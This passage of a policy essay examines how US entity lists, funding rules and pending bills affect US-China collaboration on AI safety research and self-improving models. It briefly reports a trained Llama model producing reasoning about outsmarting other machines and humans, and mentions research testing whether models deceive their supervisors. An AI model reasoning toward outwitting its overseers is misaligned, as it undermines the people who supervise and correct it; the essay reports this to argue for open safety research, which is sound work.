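The lists are a bigger problem, because several of the Chinese institutions most active in this work are on them. The Pentagon lists the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. It added Fudan University in July 2026, four months after researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars there to compare rules for frontier AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped launch a Chinese network for AI safety research in 2025, has been on the Entity List since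 March of that year.

The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that the academy's listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. The academy said its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in safety dialogues, according to *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), a report in Chinese state media. These points don't answer the Commerce Department's concerns about Chinese AI development, but they suggest that the listing has a real downside, particularly if funders treat it as a reason to end all joint work.

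Under the Pentagon's list, an American professor faces more risk from co-writing a paper on avoiding AI accidents with Tsinghua's security centre than from co-writing one on self-training models with Tsinghua's computer scientists. The Pentagon no doubt has reasons for listing a centre that works on military and strategic questions. But a policy meant to slow self-improvement and encourage work on its dangers would make the paper on self-training models the riskier one.

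The House amendment also exempts large collaborations. The 88 signatories of the Singapore Consensus would easily qualify, but four people testing whether models deceive their supervisors would not. They could seek a waiver if the work served a clearly defined scientific purpose that they could not reasonably achieve without the partner. The agency would then have to notify Congress of the individual or entity concerned, which might deter a junior professor. OMB's rule has no size exemption, so unless an official approved an exception, federal money could not pay for an American's time on a document like the Singapore Consensus if a Chinese state institution took part.

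Li's claim that research cooperation has intensified goes further than the evidence. The essay describes meetings, statements and institutions, but gives no count of joint experiments or papers. Li also once worked at the Fudan institute that hosted the March meeting. It seems safer to conclude only that unofficial dialogue has survived. Technical safety research by small joint teams is more exposed to these measures, because universities employ the researchers, federal grants often fund them and each paper has named authors.

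An exemption for safety research would help, but it would be hard to write because research meant to make models more capable can also reveal safety concerns. Absolute Zero was meant to make a model more capable, but while training a Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found a passage of reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One such passage is weak evidence of danger, and they asked for further study. Other researchers can follow it up because the team published it, whereas a company that saw the same thing in a secret project might tell nobody.

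Supporters of tight restrictions can reply that the same overlap is a reason not to grant an exemption, because if almost any training paper includes something useful for safety, almost any project could claim to be safety research. None of the funding proposals contains a narrower exemption for tests, evaluations and records of failures. Such an exemption would probably keep most of the benefit, since these reveal more about a model's weaknesses than about how to build a better one.

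### Bills that address self-improvement more directly

The proposals that come closest to restricting self-improvement itself are bills about AI companies. In early December 2026 none of them was law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company whose automated research was improving its models very quickly might then have to slow down, whether or not it planned to release them. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The draft is probably the bill that three House members announced in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office.

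Unlike a ban on a research method, a limit on growth in capabilities would treat a model that improved through its own exercises the same as one that improved because the company bought more chips. Officials wouldn't have to define self-improvement, but they would still need a reliable way to measure how fast capabilities are growing. The metrics that the Institute for Security and Technology found missing would matter here too.

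Transformer reports that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If so, the Act might do little about an unreleased model that the company uses only for its own research, where self-improvement would be most useful to the company.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had the broader stated purpose of federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier House draft focused on transparency. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a commentary on that draft, calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, because it required safety frameworks, incident reports and audits but would not have stopped a company from deploying a model after a bad audit.

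That draft applied roughly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. R-Zero would fall far below the computing threshold. In each round, the Solver answered 8,000 questions ten times each. If an answer averaged 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, a model with 4 billion parameters would need about 1.3 × 10^18 operations to write all the answers. Even if the whole project took a hundred times as much computing, it would use less than 1/700,000 of the threshold, not counting the original training of the Qwen model.

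The draft's whistleblower protections had no such threshold and covered the whole industry. They would matter to the Chinese engineer, who might be among the few people to see a dangerous result in a secret project. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer has more to lose than most by reporting such a result.

None of these bills, as their sponsors and commentators describe them, has a rule for academic papers or for research with foreign co-authors. The closest provision is in the earlier House draft, which would limit China's participation in US-led standards coalitions, according to *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The draft would also support shared testbeds and write into law a national programme that gives researchers access to AI resources. None of these provisions addresses whether a Penn State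 professor could work with Tsinghua on another paper like Absolute Zero.
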